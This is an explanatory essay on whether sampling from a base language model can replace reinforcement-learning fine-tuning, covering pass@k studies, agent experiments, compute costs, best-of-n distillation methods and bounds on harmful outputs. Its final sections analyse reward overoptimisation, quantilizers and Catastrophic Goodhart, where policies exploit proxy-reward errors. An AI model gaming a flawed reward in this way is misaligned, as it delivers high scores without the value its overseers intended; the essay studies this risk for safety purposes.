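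With so many attempts, some correct answers will be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries 64 per cent of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with an accuracy below 5 per cent. On GSM8K, the base had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, after excluding problems that the model could sometimes answer without any working, they found a sound solution to five of six problems for the base and four of six for the trained model.

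These checks depend on what counts as sound. One AIME solution the paper prints as correct uses the right formula but contains two arithmetic errors of 100 each, which cancel out. Programming is a better test because guesswork almost never produces code that passes every unit test. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern there.

Contamination could distort the comparison in either direction. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, note that many developers do not disclose their RLVR data, so it may include benchmark problems. They also found that training makes a model's answers more alike, especially on problems it has trained on. For 45 per cent of the training problems they examined, the model's answers fell into at most two patterns of reasoning, compared with 22 per cent of new problems. A model trained on benchmark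 problems would therefore look better at k = 1 and could look worse at large k, which would exaggerate the crossover. Benchmark problems in the pretraining data would instead make the base look better. The training sets in Yue and colleagues' main mathematics comparisons are public, which reduces the risk of contamination in the RLVR data but not in the pretraining data.

Their settings also affect how many nats a given k represents. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, so 256 draws mean 5.5 nats from a base that was already sharper than usual. But they gave the base no worked examples, and a good opening like those Wang and colleagues found might have let it succeed in fewer draws.

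*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a smaller study, examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With sampling, the base model answered these problems correctly 23.5 per cent of the time on average, and 64 samples per problem were enough to solve all 29. Solving each problem therefore probably requires moving about 4 nats or less from the base.

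### Sampling from a sharpened base

Power sampling, the method in *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), achieves much of the gain from training but needs no reward or checker. It aims to draw each response with a probability proportional to the fourth power of its base probability, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but it sharpens each token's probabilities separately and ignores what comes later. Suppose a model opens with A 40 per cent of the time, always with the same continuation, and with B 60 per cent of the time, with three equally likely continuations. The response that begins with A is the most likely single response. If we square the probabilities of whole responses, as in power sampling, A opens 57 per cent of them. If we square the probabilities one token at a time, as in lowering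 the temperature, A opens only 31 per cent. Power sampling therefore favours openings with one highly likely continuation over openings with several less likely ones.

Nobody can compute the powered distribution directly, because that would require summing over every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it by generating a response in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, the program picks a random point in the text so far, regenerates everything after it, and uses the probabilities of the two versions to decide which to keep. It does this ten times before generating the next block. For a typical MATH-500 answer, the procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

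| Test and model | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (programming), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

The GRPO models were trained on mathematics but not programming. Power sampling came close to them in mathematics and beat them in programming. The Phi comparison is weak evidence about sampling versus training, because GRPO left that model worse at programming than its base. Low temperature alone, which requires no extra candidates, accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH-500.

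Best-of-9 uses about as many tokens as power sampling and can move at most 2.2 nats from the base. That limit applies to choosing among whole responses drawn from the base, and power sampling avoids it by revising parts of a single response. In the earlier example, picking the most likely token at every step moved a 40-token summary 28 nats with no extra computation. So sampling can move far from the base with little computation when the target is a sharper version of the base.

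Power sampling preserved the base model's coverage on MATH-500, unlike GRPO. Its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1 and matched the base's at the largest k. But it depends on the base giving correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones. On a problem where the base usually makes the same mistake, power sampling would make that mistake more common.

### Problems the base did not solve

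Other researchers report that training can do more than make the base's existing solutions more likely. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, cite *ProRL* (2025) for the claim that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve, though that range shrank in Yue and colleagues' longest run. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent under lenient scoring. This helps someone who wants one answer, but repeated sampling from the base might have found the same solutions.

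*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It tracked problems that the base failed to solve in 256 samples. Some became solvable during training, both in a mathematics validation set and in a separate benchmark. But more problems stopped being solvable as training continued, so the overall pass@256 did not reflect these gains. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base's on difficult benchmarks.

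The base may still be able to solve a problem that it got wrong in all 256 draws. At 95 per cent confidence, that result rules out only success rates above about 1.2 per cent, which means the problem requires at least 4.4 nats. If the true rate is one in 500, there is a 60 per cent chance that one batch of 256 contains no correct answer and a 40 per cent chance that the next batch contains one, without any training in between. Some apparent gains and losses will therefore be noise. The rise in overall pass@256 on difficult benchmarks is better evidence, because it isn't limited to problems the base failed the first time.

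Training also has to find correct answers by sampling. GRPO subtracts a group's average reward from each answer's reward, so if every answer in the group is wrong, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Yue and colleagues' longest run had 450 steps, with eight answers sampled for each of 128 problems per step. That is about 230 answers for each of the 2,000 training problems, roughly as many as the base gets at pass@256, so it is not surprising that the base could keep up.

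Training can still get further than this count implies, because what the model learns on easier problems may raise its success rate on harder ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the base can already do but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. In either case, the model needs some problems it can already solve occasionally.

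### Finding the answer and recognising it

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct, as though a perfect checker were there to pick it out. Best-of-n has to select a sample using whatever score is available, so a user may not receive the correct answer even when pass@k is high. Yue and colleagues therefore use pass@k to study what a model can solve, not to measure its practical usefulness.

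Even a small error rate in the checker matters when correct answers are rare. Suppose the base solves a problem once in 256 attempts, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also one per cent of wrong ones. Only 28 per cent of the accepted answers are correct. Drawing more samples produces more accepted answers, but the share that are correct stays the same. To raise that share to 90 per cent, the checker could accept no more than about one in 2,300 wrong answers.

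More generally, if the base solves a problem with probability e⁻ᴰ, a distance of D nats, the checker's rate of false acceptances has to be well below e⁻ᴰ. A fallible checker may therefore fail before the sampling budget runs out, and with a learned reward model, larger batches can lead to worse choices. Majority voting needs no checker, but it works only if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, which is seldom true when only one sample in 256 is correct.

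Repeated sampling needs a reliable check for every new question, whereas reinforcement learning needs one only during training, when developers can choose problems whose answers they know. Checking every answer is realistic for code with good tests or for formal proofs that a program can verify. For a medical question or a business plan, there may be no comparable way to pick out a correct answer, even if the samples contain one.

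### Twenty steps in a row

The success rates of the steps in a long task multiply together. Suppose a task needs 20 steps, the base model has the same probability of getting each one right, and one mistake ruins the attempt.

| Chance of getting each step right | Cost of 20 correct steps | Whole attempts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 nats | 8 |
| 75% | 5.8 nats | 315 |
| 50% | 13.9 nats | 1 million |
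| 20% | 32 nats | 95 trillion |

If the base model has a 20 per cent chance of getting each step right, five attempts at a single step would usually include a success, and making that step reliable would take a shift of only 1.6 nats from the base. Repeated sampling would almost never complete the whole task, because the model has to get all 20 steps right in the same attempt. If training raised the success rate on each step from 20 to 95 per cent, the model would complete the task 36 per cent of the time.

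*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this kind of multiplication to argue that reinforcement learning can create new abilities. It counts a model as lacking an ability if exhaustive sampling fails to produce a solution, even when the model can carry out every step separately. Someone else might say that the base already had the ability but was unreliable. If the task takes 95 trillion attempts, this difference in wording doesn't matter to a developer who needs it done.

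Training on the whole task would also make little progress, because almost every attempt would fail and earn no reward. The model would have to learn from shorter tasks or from rewards for individual steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* tests the first possibility by training models only on single steps and evaluating them on problems that combine several. A sampler could also divide the task into steps if it could check each one before starting the next.

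The example is deliberately harsh. Real tasks often have more than one route to success, and a model may notice a mistake and correct it. If mistakes did no harm and the model always noticed them, a base that gets each step right 20 per cent of the time could complete the task in one long attempt, with about 100 tries at individual steps in total. A low success rate per step rules out sampling whole attempts only if mistakes are hard to undo.

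### What the agent experiments found

AI agents that use tools often face such tasks. An agent may need dozens of actions, each of which depends on the result of the last, and a bad action can delete a file or mislead the agent. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent may have to look up the director before it can search for the nationality. Making many separate attempts at a single search doesn't replace the ability to use the first result in a second search.

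Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that each needed two searches. They then gave the base and the trained agent 64 attempts at each new question, with up to five searches per attempt. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the first, the trained agent solved 81 and the base 77. On 100 questions where the two searches were independent, the trained agent solved 86 and the base 82. In each set, the trained agent solved five questions that the base missed and missed one that the base solved.

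On 100 mathematics problems without tools, included as a control, both solved 84. Each solved three that the other missed, so a few results can change without any overall improvement. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would arise about 22 per cent of the time. The two kinds of search question together split ten to two, and a split at least that uneven would arise about 4 per cent of the time. That is some evidence of a gain, but not much to support a claim that training extends what agents can do.

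A large gain would have been surprising on tasks this short. If the base model got each of two dependent steps right 20 per cent of the time, it would need 25 attempts on average to get both right, well within the 64 it had.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on longer tasks, which allowed between 10 and 70 turns and included programming with test feedback, database queries, tool calls and a grid game. The trained agents stayed ahead of their bases up to 128 attempts (about 5 nats), the largest number tested. The same held on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite for single answers. Zhu and colleagues' result doesn't show how many more attempts the bases would have needed to catch up.

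The paper also compared the probabilities that the trained and base models assigned to the same attempts. On Terminal-Bench, the log of the probability ratio reached about 228 for the trained agent's successful attempts. If we take that as a distance in nats, the base would need around 10⁹⁹ attempts to produce something similar. But this estimate is for imitating the trained agent, including its written reasoning, and the base could need far fewer attempts to succeed in some other way.

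There is also reason to doubt that the figure is an ordinary divergence. The log ratio reached 26 for the base's own successful attempts. Density ratios average to one over ordinary samples from the base, so a log ratio of 26 would mean that the base succeeds at most about once in 200 billion attempts. It clearly succeeds much more often, since the researchers had successful attempts to analyse. The sampling temperature may explain the discrepancy, because Zhu and colleagues used 0.6 in their evaluations. If the probabilities were calculated at the models' normal temperature, the attempts were not ordinary samples from either model.

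The number of turns mattered as much as the number of attempts. With eight attempts and the full 10 turns, the 4-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO solved 59 per cent of the programming tasks and the base solved 48 per cent. With a quarter of the turns, the trained agent solved 29 per cent and the base 34 per cent.

Comparing single actions from the same starting points suggests why. In programming, the trained agent's next action was better than the base's in only 47 per cent of cases. When the researchers introduced a mistake beforehand, the trained agent did better in 67 per cent of cases, and it completed the task 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 22.9 per cent for the base. Training seems to have made the agent better at recovering from mistakes, which helps only if it has turns left. Sampling more whole attempts from the base gives it more chances to avoid the mistake,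 but each attempt starts over without using what the last one got right.

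## What would replacing fine-tuning with sampling cost?

Best-of-n can match a trained policy on some tasks with a few dozen samples, but it has to draw them again for every query. A trained policy answers with a single sample, and the developer pays for the training once. Which is cheaper depends mostly on how many queries the model will answer.

### The break-even point

Let T be the cost of training and c the cost of generating one response. Best-of-n costs (n − 1) · c more per query than a single answer, so training becomes cheaper after

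Q = T / ((n − 1) · c)

queries. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses the same kind of formula for AI agents, dividing the one-off cost of collecting demonstrations from a stronger model by the saving on each task.

Suppose a training run samples one million episodes, about as many as the OLMo-2-7B run that Lambert shows, and the resulting model matches best-of-64 sampling. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as processing it once, so a run that trains on each sample once costs about four times as much as the sampling alone. That is the cost of four million responses, or $20,000 at the earlier price of half a cent per response. The trained model saves 63 responses per query, so the run pays for itself after 4,000,000/63, or about 63,000 queries. A service that answers a million queries a day would get there in an hour and a half.

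| Sampling that the run replaces | Break-even if updates are free | Break-even at four times the sampling cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 333,000 queries | 1.3 million queries |
| Best-of-64 | 16,000 queries | 63,000 queries |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
| Best-of-10,000 | 100 queries | 400 queries |

The factor of four is rough. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) say in *BOND* that generating text token by token is the main bottleneck of online RLHF, so the factor may be smaller when measured in computer time rather than arithmetic operations. But a developer who needs ten trial runs to find good settings uses ten times as much compute.

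Knowing which row of the table applies is even harder. In WebGPT, 64 samples did better than reinforcement learning. But *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) cites Gao and colleagues for the view that best-of-n might need as many as 10,000 samples to compete with training.

### What the formula leaves out

Best-of-n also has to score every candidate. Let s be the cost of scoring a response and u the cost of training on it. For a run of E episodes, the break-even point becomes

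Q = E · (c + s + u) / ((n − 1) · c + n · s).

In the best-of-64 example, if scoring a response takes ten times as much compute as generating it, the break-even point falls from 63,000 queries to about 20,000. Training therefore becomes worthwhile after fewer queries when the reward takes more compute to evaluate. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for diffusion models, which generate their output by gradually removing noise. Training quickly becomes worthwhile when evaluating the reward takes most of the compute, as in protein design, but searching directly can take less compute for someone who needs only a few samples.

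Sampling also adds delay, even when a program draws all n responses in parallel. The user has to wait for the slowest response and for the scoring, and cannot read the answer as the model writes it.

Choosing n separately for each prompt saves some computation, but it can add further delay if the program has to check each score before deciding whether to continue. Raman and colleagues limit this delay by using only two rounds of parallel calls. Their program draws a few responses to each prompt in a batch, estimates which prompts would gain most from more, and uses the rest of the budget on those. Suppose the budget is 50 samples for two problems, one that the model solves 95 per cent of the time and another that it solves 5 per cent of the time. An even split gives a 72 per cent chance of solving the harder problem. Drawing ten samples for each and then giving the other 30 to whichever remains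 unsolved raises that to 87 per cent. In tests with 12 pairs of language and reward models, the method remained competitive with even splits of budgets 20 per cent larger.

The formula also assumes that the reward stays the same. Best-of-n can use a new reward model from the next query onwards, whereas a trained policy needs another training run. A developer who changes the reward every week would need about 63,000 queries a week to justify training. That number is even harder to reach when the reward is tailored to one person. Raman and colleagues have in mind small personalised models that run on a user's own device. Someone who asks such a model 50 questions a day would take about three and a half years to reach 63,000.

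### Why training escapes the exponential cost

Training doesn't need the exponentially many samples that best-of-n does, because after each update it samples from the improved policy instead of the base, and responses that used to be rare are now more common.

Repeated rounds of best-of-n show how much this saves. Suppose a developer trains a policy to reproduce the base's best-of-m output exactly. (Training one model to imitate another system's output is called distillation.) Each response from the new policy is then as good as the best of m base responses, so the best of n such responses is as good as the best of nm base responses. Each round therefore multiplies the effective number of samples by n but adds only n to the number drawn. With 16 samples per round, the totals are as follows.

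| Rounds | Samples drawn per training prompt | Equivalent n from the base | Divergence from the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 1.84 nats |
| 2 | 32 | 256 | 4.55 nats |
| 4 | 64 | 66,000 | 10.1 nats |
| 10 | 160 | 1.1 trillion | 26.7 nats |

The tenth round takes no more samples than the first because its target, though 26.7 nats from the base, is only 1.84 nats from the policy it samples from. With 10,000 training prompts, all ten rounds take 1.6 million samples, or $8,000 plus the cost of the updates. Getting a single answer 26.7 nats from the base by sampling from the base would cost about $5.5 billion. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no separate rounds, but it also samples from the current policy at every step, so its progress accumulates in the same way.

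All this assumes perfect distillation, on new prompts as well as on the training prompts. Copying one winning answer teaches a model little about other questions, so it has to learn what thousands of winners have in common, and it will probably learn only part of that. If each round achieves only the effect of best-of-4, ten rounds are equivalent to best-of-a-million, at 12.9 nats. Each round also samples from the previous copy, so mistakes carry over and habits unrelated to the reward can build up. If the copy loses variety, the next round chooses among near-identical responses and gains little.

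The rounds also don't improve the reward model. By the fourth round, the policy is about 10 nats from the base model, where OpenAI saw the true reward peak. Each round could make a harmful response up to 16 times more likely if the reward model happens to score it highly. As with GRPO, the policy also learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts fail.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

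BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, uses repeated rounds of this kind. It trains a policy π to minimise a weighted sum of its two divergences from B, the best-of-n distribution:

(1 − w) · KL(B ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ B).

The first term penalises the policy for leaving out responses that best-of-n would give, and reducing it amounts to imitating the responses best-of-n selects. The second penalises the policy for giving responses that best-of-n would avoid. Each has a weakness when used alone. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that, with a pass-or-fail check, the second kind of divergence steers a model away from failing responses but may make it drop some correct solutions.

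Reducing the second term is a form of penalised reinforcement learning, because best-of-n is a reward-tilted distribution. The reward is log u, where u is the response's quantile, and β is 1/(n − 1). For best-of-64, β is about 0.016. Since log u falls steeply as u approaches zero, training on this reward mainly makes bad responses less likely.

Sessa and colleagues first trained T5, an older Google model, to summarise news articles, with n at 4, 8 and 16. Weighting the two terms equally lowered both divergences, which neither term did alone. With a fixed n, the reward soon levelled off. It kept rising when they instead used an n of 2 or 4 and, every 1,000 steps, updated the policy that supplied the samples. Both methods achieved essentially the same reward at any given divergence from the base.

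J-BOND, designed for larger models, uses best-of-2 throughout. For each prompt, it draws one response from the policy in training and two from a moving average of that policy's recent versions. On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved higher reward at the same divergence than REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, did at any of the four penalty strengths tested. J-BOND's divergence grew in proportion to the number of steps, whereas divergence in the runs of Gao and colleagues grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

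J-BOND's best version solved 54.2 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 45.4 per cent for REINFORCE. On the MATH benchmark, the gap was smaller, with scores of 28.0 and 26.8 per cent. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) report that Google also used J-BOND to fine-tune its released Gemma 1.1 models. The benchmark results compare J-BOND with other training methods, so they don't measure how close the Gemma policy came to best-of-n itself.

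There is a more direct comparison for BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues. It draws eight responses to each prompt and trains on the best and the worst. One part of the objective imitates the best response. The other looks at how far training has raised the log probability of the best response relative to the worst. For an exact copy of best-of-n, this rise averages

(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) nats,

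and the objective penalises departures from that figure. At n = 8 it is about 18 nats, even though best-of-8 is only 1.2 nats from the base, because best-of-8 makes the worst responses extremely rare.

The model needs both imitation and comparison. Imitating winning responses alone brought only a marginal improvement. With the comparison alone, a policy can satisfy the objective by making both responses less likely, as long as the probability of the worst one falls further. The lost probability then goes to other responses, often very long ones.

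Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. In dialogue, the trained policy beat the base about 85 per cent of the time with one sample per query. True best-of-8 sampling would win 88.9 per cent of the time, and best-of-6 85.7 per cent. Other methods that learn from pairs of responses needed responses nearly twice as long on average to reach similar win rates.

With such a small n, training saves compute overall only after many queries. BoNBoN generated about 854,000 responses to about 107,000 dialogue prompts and trained on a quarter of the responses. By the earlier rule of thumb, this takes as much compute as generating 1.5 million responses. The trained model then generates one response per query instead of eight, so it makes up for that compute after about 214,000 queries.

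### Training a policy that will be sampled from

A developer can also combine training and sampling. If a policy has learned best-of-16 perfectly, picking the best of four of its responses gives best-of-64. This requires three extra responses per query, instead of the 63 needed with sampling alone.

Standard training improves the average response, but best-of-4 sampling uses only the best of four, so standard training is not ideal preparation for it. A policy that gives an excellent answer one time in three and a poor one otherwise has an 80 per cent chance of giving at least one excellent answer in four attempts. Under best-of-4, it may well do better than a policy that is always fairly good.

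In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) train the policy for the selection that will follow. They prove that penalised reinforcement learning can still find the best policy for this purpose with a suitably transformed reward. Their program draws 100 base responses to each training prompt and uses them to convert each score into a quantile, u. For best-of-4, it trains on e^(10u) instead of u. With u as the reward, improving a response from the 50th percentile to the 90th is worth four times as much as improving it from the 90th to the 100th, but with e^(10u) the second improvement is worth 1.75 times as much as the first.

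The InfAlign paper compared the best of four responses from each trained policy with the best of four from the base, using Google's PaLM-2 S. InfAlign's win rate was up to 3 per cent higher than the best alternative's for helpful dialogue and up to 8 per cent higher for Reddit summaries. The alternatives included BOND and BoNBoN. A different transformation, meant to prepare a model for attackers who repeat a request until they get a harmful answer, improved the win rate of the worst of several responses by up to 5 per cent. A larger model judged all these comparisons, and it agrees with human preferences only about 77 per cent of the time, so people might not notice the smaller gains.

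Other methods select before the response is finished. In step-by-step selection, a program draws several candidates for the next step, keeps the best and continues from there. With 16 candidates at each of ten steps, it generates about as much text as best-of-16 but can move about 18 nats from the base, because the divergences of the steps add up. It needs a score that works on unfinished responses, and each step can start only after the previous choice is made. Raman and colleagues also mention TreeBoN and speculative rejection, which drop weak candidates early. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes speculative rejection as a way to reduce computation and still find high-reward responses, but this works only if early scores predict final ones. Token-level guidance, as in controlled decoding and ARGS, adjusts the probability of each possible next token according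 to the reward it is likely to lead to. This requires access to those probabilities and an estimate of future reward at every token, whereas best-of-n needs only finished responses and their scores.

### When sampling is enough

Sampling can replace training when there are few queries, the base needs only a modest shift, and each new answer can be scored reliably. A mathematician with 500 conjectures and a program that checks proofs would need 500,000 responses to try best-of-1,000 on all of them, which is an eighth of the compute of the million-episode run. Sampling also suits a developer who changes the reward every few days, or who wants to test a reward model before starting a training run.

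For a busy service, sampling makes more sense as a supplement to fine-tuning than as a replacement. Fine-tuning can improve the answers to all queries, and the service can draw a few extra samples when a mistake would have serious consequences or when answers are easy to check, as with code that comes with tests.

Sampling can't replace or supplement training if nothing can score the answers when the query arrives, or if the user can't wait for complete responses. It also adds little when a trained policy's responses are nearly all alike. On a task like the earlier one, with 20 steps where any mistake means failure, neither sampling nor training on whole attempts would make much progress. The developer would first have to train the model with demonstrations, easier practice tasks or rewards for partial progress.

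## What does a small divergence guarantee about harmful outputs?

The choice between sampling and training depends on the risk of harmful outputs as well as on compute. Best-of-n returns only responses that the base model generated, and at practical values of n it stays within a few nats of the base. It does limit how likely harmful outputs can be, but that limit doesn't follow from the small divergence. Another policy with the same divergence can produce a kind of harmful output more than a quarter of the time, even if the base model produces it only once in a million responses.

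### The n-times bound

Suppose the base writes a particular harmful response with probability p. Best-of-n can return that response only if it turns up among the n draws. By the formula used earlier for pass@k,

P(best-of-n returns the response) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n·p.

The last step holds because the chance that at least one of n draws is harmful can't exceed the sum of the n separate chances. If p is one in a million, best-of-64 returns a harmful response at most 0.0064 per cent of the time, or about once in 15,600 queries.

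The proof doesn't use the reward model, so the bound holds even if the harmful response gets the highest possible score. It also holds for any group of responses, with p as their total probability.

With a reasonable reward model, harmful outputs will usually be less common than the bound allows. By the density ratio from Beirami and colleagues, best-of-64 makes a response at the 99th percentile of the base's scores about 34 times as likely, but makes one at the 90th percentile about a twelfth as likely. A harmful response becomes more likely only if the reward model scores it above nearly 94 per cent of the base's responses.

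### Quantilizers

Selecting from the better part of a trusted distribution is an older idea in AI safety. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. She was concerned about agents that maximise an incomplete goal, such as making money on the stock market without regard to whether this causes a crash. Her alternative, according to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), is a quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The trusted distribution might be the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them.

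Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Q(a) is at most D(a)/q, because actions in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely and the rest disappear. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

The expected cost of choosing from the top 10 per cent is therefore at most 10 times the expected cost under the trusted distribution, and at most 100 times for the top 1 per cent. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

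Best-of-n satisfies the same inequality with n in place of 1/q. For rewards that follow a bell curve, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1/64 raises the average reward by 2.51 standard deviations, compared with 2.34 for best-of-64. Both have the same limit on expected harm, although the quantilizer is about a nat further from the base. The rewind-and-repeat method described earlier builds a quantilizer by drawing responses until one passes a fixed threshold.

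The guarantee is only useful if the base's expected cost is still acceptable when multiplied by n. Suppose a harmful response does $10 million of damage and the base writes one in a million queries. The expected damage is then $10 per query from the base and up to $640 from best-of-64. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, makes the related assumption that designers may forget some failures when they write a reward, but shouldn't overlook the mistakes they often make themselves. The reward would then penalize the common failures, and the bound would limit the harm from rare ones.

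Unselected draws also have to be harmless, as text that nobody reads is. An agent that makes 64 attempts on a live computer system carries out all 64 sets of actions, whichever attempt the program selects. Unless the attempts run in an isolated copy of the system, the expected damage is 64 times that of a single attempt by the base model, however good the reward model is.

### What a KL limit allows

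Now suppose we know only that a policy is within a certain number of nats of the base. Let the base produce some harm with probability p, and let the policy raise this to a, while keeping the proportions among harmful responses and among harmless ones as they were. The log ratio is then log(a/p) for every harmful response and log((1 − a)/(1 − p)) for every other response, so

KL = a · log(a/p) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

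Any other policy with the same rate of harm must be at least this far from the base. The formula measures the evidence from learning only whether a response was harmful, and seeing the whole response provides at least as much. Solving for a therefore gives the highest rate of harm that any policy can have at a given divergence.

The formula for best-of-64 gives a divergence of 3.17 nats. If the base model produces a harmful output with probability p of one in a million and the trained policy does so with probability a of 0.27, then a ln(a/p) is 0.27 × 12.5, or 3.38 nats, and (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)) is −0.23. The total is 3.15 nats, so a policy can produce the harm 27 per cent of the time without exceeding the divergence of best-of-64.

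| Base probability of the harm | Most that best-of-64 can produce it | Most that any policy within 3.17 nats can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.64% | 42% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0064% | 27% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000064% | 18% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000000064% | 13% |

Under a limit of K nats, the harm rate can't exceed (K + log 2)/log(1/p), where p is the harm's rate under the base model. This bound is close to the exact maximum when p is small, and it falls slowly as the harm gets rarer, in inverse proportion to log(1/p). If a one-in-a-million harm becomes another million times rarer, the worst case for best-of-64 falls by a factor of a million, but the worst case under the KL limit only halves. To guarantee a rate of at most 0.0064 per cent for the one-in-a-million harm by limiting KL alone, a developer would need a limit of about 0.0002 nats, roughly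 a thousandth of the divergence of best-of-2.

A small KL divergence allows a large increase in harmful responses because KL averages the log ratio over the policy's own responses. The policy in the example makes harmful responses 270,000 times as likely, but they carry only 27 per cent of the weight in that average because it produces them only 27 per cent of the time. Best-of-64 protects against such an increase because it never makes any response more than 64 times as likely. A policy can have a small KL divergence without any such limit on the density ratio.

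Training would produce the worst case only if the reward strongly favoured the harm. With a bounded reward and a KL penalty of weight β, the density ratio at the exact optimum is at most exp((highest reward − base's average reward)/β). For a reward of 0 or 1, that is at most about 2.7 when β is 1, but it can reach about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The ratio has no such limit if the reward is unbounded, and real training may not reach the optimum.

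### When a few scores are enormous

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows a more extreme failure of KL limits. The paper models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and almost no divergence from the base, but are no more useful than the base.

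To construct one, choose a high score t and make the policy produce responses scoring above t a fraction c/t of the time. Each contributes more than t, so together they raise the average reward by at least about c, however high t is. If the base produces such scores with probability p(t), the divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/p(t)).

For a heavy-tailed reward, log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. Suppose p(t) is 1/t³ and c is 10. When t is 1,000, one response in 100 comes from the extreme group, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. When t is a million, only one in 100,000 does, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. The average proxy reward rises by about 15 in both cases. The true reward hardly changes as long as it is not heavy-tailed itself, because nearly all responses are still ordinary.

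For a bell curve, log(1/p(t)) grows roughly as t²/2, so the same method requires more nats as t rises. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

Independence matters a lot here. In one of their counterexamples, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for average ones. The highest scores then come from average responses with large errors, so optimisation gains nothing in the limit, even though neither distribution has a heavy tail. They suspect that a dependence of this kind explains the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed.

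They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve, as did the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify.

Since sampling rarely finds extreme scores, they also ran a gradient-guided search for high-scoring token sequences. The best one had a log probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would be 13.35 nats from the base and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, much less than a filter could gain at the same divergence. This suggests that these reward models don't have the problem, although a better search might find worse sequences, and future rewards might behave differently. For example, an agent rewarded according to its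 trading profits would have a heavy-tailed reward. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but the agent would then have no reason to avoid the largest losses.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, both the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow. They worry more about a fixed cap on the divergence. Once the average reward is large, a policy under such a cap may gain more reward by making its rare extreme responses more extreme while the rest get worse.

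Selection can also fail to improve the true reward. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Kwa and colleagues prove that if a filter keeps only responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, the average true reward of those responses returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. This happens because, when errors are heavy-tailed, a very high proxy score usually comes from a very large error. The n-times bound still limits how common any harm becomes, but it doesn't guarantee that selection improves the responses.

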